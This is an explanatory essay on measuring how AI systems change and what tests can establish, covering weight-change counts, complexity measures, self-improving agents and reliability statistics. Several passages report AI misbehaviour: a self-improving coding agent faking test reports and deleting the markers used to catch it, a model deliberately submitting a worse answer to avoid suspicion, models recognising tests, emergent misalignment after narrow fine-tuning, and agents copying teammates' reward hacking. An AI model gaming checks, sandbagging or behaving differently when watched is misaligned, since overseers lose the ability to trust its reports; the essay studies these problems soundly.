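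Neural networks have a problem that makes a simple count of changed weights unreliable. Take a network with inputs x and y and two hidden neurons, which set negative totals to zero. The first neuron computes 2x − y, and the output multiplies its result by 3. The second computes 0.5x + 4y, and the output multiplies its result by −2. If we swap the two neurons and keep each one's connections, the weights change as follows:

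| | Weight on x | Weight on y | Weight to output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First neuron, before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| First neuron, after | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| Second neuron, before | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| Second neuron, after | 2 | −1 | 3 |

All six weights are different, but the output is the same for every input because adding two numbers in either order gives the same sum. The neurons in a layer of ten can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, all with the same output. But changing only the 3 to a −3 would change the output whenever the first neuron is active.

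This mainly affects comparisons between separately trained networks, because further training of one network is unlikely to swap its neurons. Developers usually turn a text predictor into a chatbot through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

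Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, kept 86 per cent of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

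The changed weights were scattered through nearly every part of the models, so researchers could not use the count to find a small region to study separately. But when Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting models were almost identical to the originals and on average did slightly better on tests.

### A count that depends on rounding

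Later work showed that much of this difference comes from how computers store weights. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant figures. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, which is 0.0025 for a weight of 0.64. Reinforcement learning usually moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so it can push a weight in the same direction hundreds of times before the stored number changes.

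Training software therefore keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small changes add up. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights received a signal to change at each step, yet in the same training about 99 per cent looked the same after rounding to 16 bits. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern across number formats, with the share of weights that appear unchanged being small in 32 bits and largest in 8 bits.

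The rule for deciding whether a weight has changed also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.000005 could double and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that accounts for each weight's size, and found that reinforcement learning had left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged in a newer set of models. When they trained with larger steps, most of this apparent stability disappeared.

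Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights and were trained by reinforcement learning on different data. Of the weights in one layer that changed in either of two models, about 58 per cent changed in both, compared with roughly 43 per cent expected by chance. The starting network therefore partly determines which weights change. But the overlap disappeared when they first rewrote the network in a mathematically equivalent form with different weights, so the finding depends on which of the equivalent forms is used.

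Two models can change the same weights and still learn different things. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning and found them almost at right angles in nearly every layer, so knowing how one model's weights had moved would barely help to predict how the other's had.

### A small addition with broad effects

Even an accurate count would not show how much a model's behaviour had changed. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained language models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical recommendations. The models also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The worst-affected models did this about 40 per cent of the time.

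Turner and colleagues produced the effect in a model with 14 billion parameters by training a single addition to one of its 48 layers. The addition consists of two lists, one with 13,824 numbers and the other with 5,120. Multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second gives about 71 million adjustments, one for each weight in one part of the layer. The change can be counted as about 19,000 trained numbers or about 71 million changed weights. Both counts are less than 1 per cent of the model's parameters, and neither is a reason to expect that its answers would become worse on so many subjects.

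A small number of changes is therefore poor evidence that a model is still safe. But it can help someone decide where to look, and comparing a fine-tuned model with its original is easier than explaining either from scratch.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

People may be most tempted to count changes in self-developing systems, which can alter themselves faster than people can read the changes. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed such systems in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. At the time, programs that repeatedly get better at improving themselves were purely theoretical, but programs that modified their own code were already common. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection, changing how their code looks without changing what it does, much as swapping two neurons does. Yampolskiy expected that a truly self-improving program might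 replace most of its code from one generation to the next. The count would then be high every time and would be little help in identifying which generation mattered.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is an early working system of this general kind. It is a programming assistant made of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. At each step, the system picks an earlier version of itself from an archive, examines where that version failed on a set of programming problems, and rewrites the code to fix one of those failures. If the new version still works, it joins the archive with its score. After 80 steps, the system had gone from solving 20 per cent of the problems on one benchmark, SWE-bench, to solving 50 per cent.

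The language model's weights didn't change, so a count of changed weights would be zero even though the system's score more than doubled. A count of changed lines of code would show that the code had changed, but it would not separate the useful edits from the rest. Many of the useful edits were simple, such as letting the assistant view part of a file instead of the whole file, or having it make several attempts and choose the best.

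The archive is much more informative than either count because it records each version's parent, what changed and how the score moved. Some of the best version's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, as in Avida. A researcher could remove an edit from a later version and rerun the tests to see whether the improvement depended on it.

A reader of the archive still could not tell how the assistant would behave on problems outside the benchmark. An edit may be a new instruction to the language model, and a reader cannot predict from the instruction how the model will respond in every case. Small rises in score may also be luck, because the same version can solve a slightly different set of problems each time it runs.

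The system can also interfere with the evidence. Zhang and colleagues noticed that versions of the assistant sometimes reported running tests that they had never run. They asked the system to fix this, and detected false reports using markers that the code printed whenever the assistant actually used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers. The score alone looked like a success, but the researchers could find out what had happened because the archive kept the edit. Such an archive is trustworthy only if the system it records cannot change it.

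Later systems have made their records harder to interpret. Wenyi Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), found that a version's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be. Their system therefore judges each version largely by its descendants' results, so an edit's importance may become clear only many edits later. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and another group let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes its improvements. A reader of its record then has to know which procedure was in use at each point, just as a biologist has to know when the mutT fault appeared.

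In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) conjectures that people could reason about self-modifying systems more easily if the changes were small and gradual. He found very little research on which properties survive when a system modifies itself. The bad-advice experiment suggests that "small" would have to mean a small change in behaviour, since changing very few numbers can affect answers on many subjects. Bukatin also suggests introducing each change in only a few copies of a system at first, or running the new part slowly and speeding it up as confidence grows. These precautions limit the damage from a bad change even if nobody can predict how large its effects will be.

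## What tracking complexity can show

Researchers can measure how complex a system is at each stage, instead of counting its changes, and plot the results as a curve. People can follow the curve even when they can't understand the system itself, but its meaning depends on the measure, and some popular measures score noise highest.

### Measures that rank noise highest

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record each symbol from a source whose probabilities are known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, the most possible with two outcomes, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, is also highest for random strings. A page of random letters therefore scores higher than a page of Shakespeare on both measures, even though it is less organised.

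Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) ran into this problem in *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* when they ran each of the 256 simplest cellular automata for 512 steps and compressed the final row of cells with a standard algorithm. The disordered rules had the longest compressed rows, and the rules that produce lasting, moving structures came in the middle. But a rule whose disorder was still spreading could also have a middling compressed length. They then compressed rows from two different times together, which saves space if patterns persist. This test alone favoured rules that merely copied or shifted the row. It picked out structured behaviour only when they also required the compressed length to grow.

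Other measures are meant to leave out random details. Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in the 1990s, is the length of the shortest description of a thing's regularities. A million coin flips score low because "a million fair coin flips" describes everything regular about them. No program can compute effective complexity in general, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Someone also has to decide which features count as regularities.

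Statistical complexity, a measure James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced, is the least information about the past that a predictor must keep to predict as well as possible. For coin flips it is zero, since the past doesn't help. For a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, it is 1 bit, which records the last symbol. Researchers can estimate it from data when the predictor needs only a few states, but a predictor of English would need far too many.

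Thomas McCabe's 1976 measure of a program's complexity is easy to compute exactly. It counts the independent paths through the code, which for a single routine is usually the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Newton's square-root program has one decision, whether to stop or repeat, so it scores 2. Training a neural network changes its weights but not the code that runs it, so the score stays the same and can't be used to track training.

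It is hard to say which of these measures is right. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, points out that there is no agreed list of complex systems to test a definition against, whereas biologists can test a definition of life against things everyone agrees are alive. Chu recommends leaving "complexity" as an informal idea and tracking quantities with a clear meaning, such as the number of functional parts.

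### Information that selection preserves

The amount of information a genome holds about its environment has a fairly clear meaning. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, call this physical complexity and estimate it from the variation within a population. If changing a letter of the genome does harm, selection removes the organisms that carry the change, so nearly all the survivors have the same letter there. Mutations make a letter vary across the population if it makes no difference to the organism.

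The formula is C = ℓ − ΣH<sub>i</sub>, where ℓ is the length of the genome and H<sub>i</sub> is the entropy of site i across the population. With logarithms to the base of the alphabet's size, each site's entropy lies between 0 and 1. Here is an example with four sites of DNA:

| Site | Letters in the population | Entropy | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All A | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Half A, half G | 0.5 | 0.5 |
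| 3 | A, C, G and T in equal shares | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | All C | 0 | 1 |

The entropies add up to 1.5, so the complexity is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 letters, or 5 bits. A long stretch of useless DNA adds almost nothing to the complexity. Complexity also depends on where the organism lives. In an example from Adami and colleagues, the genome of a bacterium that causes respiratory disease holds almost a million letters of information in a human nose and close to none in most other places, where the bacterium can't survive.

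They tested the idea in Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which EQU later evolved. Each program had 100 instructions, chosen from 28 possible ones. To measure a program's complexity, they made every version of it with one instruction changed, sampled versions with up to eight changes, and checked which still worked as well as the original. Complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions during one major transition that took 203 generations. A map of the entropy at each site showed where the new "gene" was, because the sites there had stopped varying.

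The size of the rise depends on the method. It is about 6 instructions by the main calculation, 6.4 if one ignores interactions between mutations, and 3.0 if one counts only neutral mutations, not beneficial ones, as harmless. The measure can also be temporarily too high after a successful program takes over, because its descendants are nearly identical for a while and even their useless instructions look essential. When Adami and colleagues followed the whole population, their curve therefore overshot after each transition and then settled.

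They also argue that physical complexity can't fall if the environment and genome length stay fixed and the population is large, asexual and already in equilibrium. Under these conditions, a mutation that destroys information lowers fitness, so selection removes it. If the environment changes, some of the information becomes useless and complexity can drop.

Physical complexity is harder to interpret outside such experiments. Chu notes that it is highest when every genome in the population is identical, that its maximum depends on genome length, and that nobody knows how to apply it to a jumbo jet. When all the species in an ecosystem are measured together, having more species also lowers the score, because their genomes differ. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* suggests measuring each species separately and adding up the results. *Some Techniques for the Measurement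 of Complexity in Tierra* (Standish, 1999) mentions another criticism, that Avida's programs don't interact directly and keep evolving only because researchers reward them for set tasks. The rise in their complexity may therefore depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

Something that starts simple can become more complex by chance, so a rise in complexity doesn't by itself show that selection favours it. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, checked for this by evolving virtual creatures to move around, and found that the complexity of their bodies rose more than chance would predict. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved the brains of simple maze-running organisms and found that their minimum complexity increased with fitness.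 However, a brain can be more complex than its performance requires, so high complexity is weak evidence that it performs well.

### How precisely the weights must be set

A trained network usually has no population of relatives to compare it with, but researchers can ask a similar question by checking how much small changes to its weights affect the loss. If the loss hardly changes, the network doesn't depend on the weights' exact values. The learning coefficient measures this dependence. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the coefficient to the region around one trained network.

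Imagine all the settings of the weights near the trained ones whose loss is within some small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region. In the simplest cases V is proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (In other cases there is an extra logarithmic factor.)

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so the allowed range has length 2ε<sup>1/2</sup> and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the length is 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> and the coefficient is 1/4. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the range from ±0.1 to ±0.01 when the loss is w², but only from ±0.32 to ±0.1 when it is w⁴. A weight that has no effect has a coefficient of 0, because its range doesn't shrink.

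The coefficient λ also measures how fast description length grows as the permitted error shrinks. Each time the permitted error halves, it takes another λ bits to specify weights that are good enough. That is half a bit when the error is w² and a quarter of a bit when it is w⁴.

If the loss curves upwards like w² in every direction, a model with d weights has a coefficient of d/2, so the coefficient gives no information beyond the number of weights. Neural networks have lower values because many changes to their weights cancel out. For instance, in a network that sets negative totals to zero, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove that rewriting a model's weights in a smooth, reversible way doesn't change the coefficient. Swapping two neurons therefore doesn't affect it, although the swap makes a count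 of changed weights misleading.

Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights and take many small random steps, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point. They multiply the average rise in loss by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. The pull towards the starting point needs careful tuning because the steps must cover the whole low-loss region without straying into a neighbouring one, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains. That paper uses the coefficient to follow networks as they learn to sort lists.

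The estimates matched the known values for deep linear networks (a simplified type of network) with up to 100 million parameters. For practical networks the true values are unknown, so researchers can only compare estimates made under similar conditions. In an image classifier, training settings that led to better accuracy on new images also gave lower estimates. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so researchers could not have seen this difference from the loss alone.

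### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout training for a small language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

| Training steps | Main change they found |
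| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some components began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Other components completed an induction circuit |
| After 17,000 | None |

An induction circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

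This method requires no prior knowledge of how the model works, whereas Nanda's group had to work out what the adding mechanism was before they could track its growth. Runs with different random seeds also gave similar stages. But a levelling-off in the curve doesn't show what has changed, so Hoogland and colleagues had to design separate tests for each model to find out. Because they looked for changes after using the curve to set the boundaries between stages, they might have found something to report in almost any period. They present the work as two case studies and say that a causal link has yet to be shown.

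The curve also did not show the beginning of an important change. The components that later formed the induction circuit began to connect in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues say that only large-scale changes are likely to show up as separate stages. They mention work from 2025 that gives more detail by measuring the coefficient for separate parts of a network and on different kinds of data.

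A fall in complexity doesn't always mean that a model has found a more general rule. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second model to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, the model's estimated complexity fell sharply as many of the weights in one component went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

### From memorising to generalising

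In some small networks, complexity falls as the network discovers a general rule. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. These tasks can produce a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking.

DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity by how far they could compress the weights. Ordinary file compression barely showed the change, because much of what the weights store is noise left over from the random start and training. So they first simplified the weights by rounding them and replacing large tables of weights with approximations that need fewer numbers. They searched for the most compressible version whose loss stayed within a set distance of the original's, and the resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with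 ordinary compression. Like effective complexity, this measure leaves out random detail, and the permitted change in loss determines what counts as random.

Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised, but only in networks trained with some pressure towards simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights. Without that pressure, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. In the main results, the loss was allowed to change by up to 1, which is a lot for a network that makes almost no errors, but the rise and fall also appeared at other settings. The method of simplification mattered more than this limit. With rounding alone, the pattern was unclear for addition and subtraction in networks trained with only the usual penalty on large weights.

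Complexity rose and then fell for all four operations, so the curve shows that a network has probably found a rule, but not whether the rule is for adding or dividing. Researchers have to test the network's answers to identify the operation, and examine its internal workings to learn how it does the calculation.

Low complexity can also limit how much a network overfits, meaning how much worse it does on new examples than on those it trained on. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound of this form:

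error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the network's complexity, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A simple network can't store the answers to a very large number of examples one by one, so if it gets them right, it has probably found a pattern.

Their own networks were far too complex for the bound to be useful. The networks for addition and multiplication trained on about 2,550 examples, so each would have to compress to less than about a kilobyte for the second term to be less than 1, and none came close. With more data, the bound can be useful for more complex networks. Other researchers have obtained informative bounds for large language models by training them in a way that makes them highly compressible. Even then, the bound covers only the average error on examples from the same source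 as the training data, so a model could satisfy it and still fail badly on a rare kind of input.

### Learners that rewrite themselves

A self-developing system can change the set of rules it is able to learn, which weakens the usual protection against overfitting. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when that protection still holds.

The standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough examples, a learner will very probably choose a rule nearly as good as the best one available, wherever the examples come from. This holds only if the set of available rules has limited capacity. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that split a line at a single cut-off, with either side labelled positive, can produce every labelling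 of two points. They can't label three points positive, negative, positive in order, so their VC dimension is 2.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d has a capacity of d + 1. Suppose the agent raises the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has. With 20 distinct points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect score is no evidence that the agent will sort the next point correctly. Without a limit on the degree, the agent loses the guarantee, even though each increase improved its score.

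They prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the combined set of rules the agent could ever reach has limited capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough. For example, each version of an agent might contain just one fixed rule and so have no flexibility. But if the agent can turn itself into any of infinitely many versions, it may be able to match any data.

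Wang and colleagues propose accepting a modification to an agent only if it passes two tests. It must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new version must stay within a family of rules whose capacity people limited before looking at those data. With an allowance for sampling error, each accepted change very probably reduces the true error by at least some amount τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the starting error is 30 per cent, the best possible is 10 per cent and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. The method fails if the agent can rewrite the tests, and Wang and colleagues only partly solve the problem of protecting them.

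For real systems, the size of the capacity relative to the data matters more than whether it is finite. Suppose an agent's code can never exceed a megabyte, or 8 million bits, and everything else about the agent stays fixed. It could become about 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> different programs, so its capacity is at most about 8 million. That is finite, but a benchmark with a few hundred problems is far too small for the guarantee to be useful. A much tighter limit would need a good estimate of which programs the agent can reach, and Wang and colleagues consider finding such estimates the main practical problem.

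An agent can generalise well without the guarantee. Large neural networks often do, even though their capacity is too high for worst-case theory to explain why. The theorem also assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of an agent at work. Keeping the guarantee would not show that the agent had learned what its developers wanted, because a low-capacity agent can learn to cheat reliably if its score rewards cheating, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

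## What behaviour can establish by itself

Change counts and complexity curves are indirect evidence about what a system does. Anyone can test its behaviour more directly by giving it tasks and watching, without reading its structure. How much they can conclude depends on how many tests they run, whether the tests resemble real use, and what they already know about the system's structure.

### Turing's test and Hillis's sorting programs

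In his 1950 paper, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Some critics held that a machine without feelings could not really think, however well it talked. Turing replied that we can't observe other people's feelings either, and that we usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

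The computer scientist Danny Hillis made a similar argument about trusting programs. In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* (1996), he describes using a genetic algorithm to produce programs that sort words alphabetically. The final program sorted perfectly and was more efficient than any he could have written, but he couldn't explain how it worked. In an interview recorded in 2016, *Recreating evolution inside a computer* (Web of Stories), he adds that he could see every line of such programs but couldn't explain why those instructions should sort numbers.

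Hillis then asks whether anyone should let a program like this fly an aeroplane. He points out that passengers already trust human pilots, whose brains came from a similar process. He has much less confidence in the aeroplane, which engineers designed very precisely. His 1998 book *The Pattern on the Stone* makes the same case. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) quotes him saying he would rather fly with evolved software than with software he wrote himself, provided it had evolved among thousands of "full-time adversaries" looking for its faults.

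Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of instructions such as "compare the third and seventh numbers, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". He pitted them against adversaries he called parasites, which were sets of test cases that scored well when the networks failed to sort them. The best network for 16 numbers used 65 comparisons when evolved without parasites and 61 when evolved with them. The shortest network people had found used 60.

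The comparison with pilots is weaker than it looks. People have been flying aircraft for more than a century, and pilots are similar enough that the record of one is evidence about the next. Nearly all pilots also want to survive the flight. For a newly evolved program, the only evidence is its own test results, and parasites can find only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to score. Kelly reports that when a student asked the biologist Stuart Kauffman how to be sure evolution won't create something you don't want, Kauffman replied that you can't.

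### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and storing the whole list in a machine. Each time the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block thought this machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, even though it would do as well in an hour's test as the people who wrote the list.

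Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Addition on a 113-hour clock is a less extreme example of behaviour that can be produced in different ways. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied does it by rotation. A stored table of all 12,769 answers would give the same answer to every sum, so no test of the answers could distinguish the table from the network.

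Nobody could build Block's machine. If the interrogator could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, 30 turns would allow 10<sup>90</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, because it is about what intelligence is. But the size limit matters when testing a real machine. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), argued that no machine small enough to exist could pass a sufficiently long test by looking up replies, so a machine that passes must be doing something more general.

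Shieber's argument depends on a structural fact, the limit on the machine's size. The same reasoning works for language models. A model can store only a limited number of facts in its parameters, so it can't have memorised the answers to questions drawn from a much larger range. But it could answer nearly every question by general rules and still store one reply to a secret phrase, which a tester would be very unlikely to type by chance.

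### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so a long clean record would be surprising if p were large. To find the largest p still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p. The result, called the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

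After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 uses. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests with no failures, or about 4.7 billion with one.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test systems such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

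Engineers normally fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program went from failing on 98 per cent of inputs to failing on 0.08 per cent as the experimenters removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once 23 bugs had been removed. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

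Another approach is to run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and compare their answers. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that experiments with multiple versions cast doubt on it. Separate teams can make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two AI models trained on similar data may likewise make the same mistakes, so a developer who uses one to check the other can't simply multiply their failure rates.

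Some of these calculations are less discouraging for AI. Butler and Finelli assumed that few testers could afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system, whereas AI companies can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. They also showed that a system that handles one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

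Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more hopeful, showing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For ordinary uses of AI, modest reliability may be enough. A customer-service assistant that gives one bad answer in 10,000 is acceptable to many companies, and a tester can establish that rate in a practical number of trials.

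### Forecasting failures that have not happened

A count of passes and failures leaves out near misses. A language model picks each token at random from calculated probabilities, so it may have a small chance of giving a dangerous answer to a query even when it gives a safe one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates this chance for each query in a test set and uses the highest values to predict the risk across many more queries.

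They take the ten highest probabilities and assume that the logarithm of the highest one changes with the number of queries according to a power law. Here is an invented example in which every hundredfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros:

| Number of queries | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst query |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 |
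| 100 million | 1 in 10 |

A tester could measure the first two rows and predict the other two. If the tester had run the model only once on each of the 10,000 queries, the dangerous answer would almost certainly never have appeared, and the tester would have missed the trend.

Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They warn that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set, because they rely on only ten values, and that the set may be too small to show the pattern among the most extreme cases. The method also assumes that the worst future queries will follow the trend of the worst ones so far, which may not hold for a secret phrase that triggers a stored reply.

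### Machines that no outside test can identify

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what someone could learn about a machine just by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input can move the machine to another state, and the state determines the output.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a finite-state machine if the tester knows nothing about how many states it has. After any such experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently later. For example, a lamp that first lights on the millionth press of a button looks the same for 999,999 presses as one that never lights.

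The lamp needs about a million states to count the presses, so a tester who knows that it has at most 100 states can rule out that it is counting them. More generally, if two machines with at most n states each behave differently, some sequence of no more than 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. For machines with ten states and two buttons, trying all 524,288 sequences of 19 presses is enough, if the tester can restart the machine each time. But the number of sequences to try grows very quickly with the number of states. A lock that opens only for one 20-digit code needs only about 21 states, but a tester might have to try 10<sup>20</sup> codes.

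A limit on the number of states is therefore of little practical use for a modern AI system, because an agent with only a megabyte of memory can have up to 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> states. More specific knowledge of a system's structure can help far more, as Hillis's sorting networks show. Sixteen different numbers can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, too many to test comfortably. But a theorem shows that a sorting network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort every list of numbers. There are only 65,536 such lists of length 16, so a tester can prove that a network is perfect without knowing why it works.

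The tester can use the theorem because they know that the network consists entirely of fixed comparisons and swaps. An arbitrary program could sort every list of 0s and 1s and still fail to sort 3, 1, 2. Nobody has found a comparable theorem for a language model's answers.

### When tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that test inputs come from the same source as those in real use. A further problem is that people and AI models may recognise a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The best model told the two apart well, though not as well as people did, and models have become much more capable since.

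*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples of models acting on such suspicions. One model read that its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, preferred one option and its developer another. It decided that the grader's preference was a trap and chose the developer's preferred option. In another example, reported by Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues picked their own transcripts for illustration, so these show that models can behave this way but not how often.

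Even a large number of tests can provide little evidence about a model that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of them. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 100 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. The upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is then 3 per cent, rather than the 0.03 per cent that 10,000 unrecognised tests would give.

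Tests can also mislead when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Many tests examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models and counted how often they cheated to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among agents that saw a record of a teammate's cheat succeeding, 94 per cent cheated too, and 34 per cent cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

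In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The 3/n rule applies only when failures are independent, and these were not. A tester who examined 256 agents separately could see very little cheating and badly underestimate how much would occur once the agents could read one another's work.

### Separating motives with contrasting beliefs

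Even a model that never recognises a test can behave well for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reward-seeking models, which do whatever they believe their grader will score highly. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two.

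The researchers solved this by changing what the models believed. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader and another authority had opposite preferences. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. In one pair, the first copy learned that the grader liked double quotation marks in code and the developer liked single ones, and the second copy learned the opposite. If the copies used different marks, the difference showed which authority the model followed.

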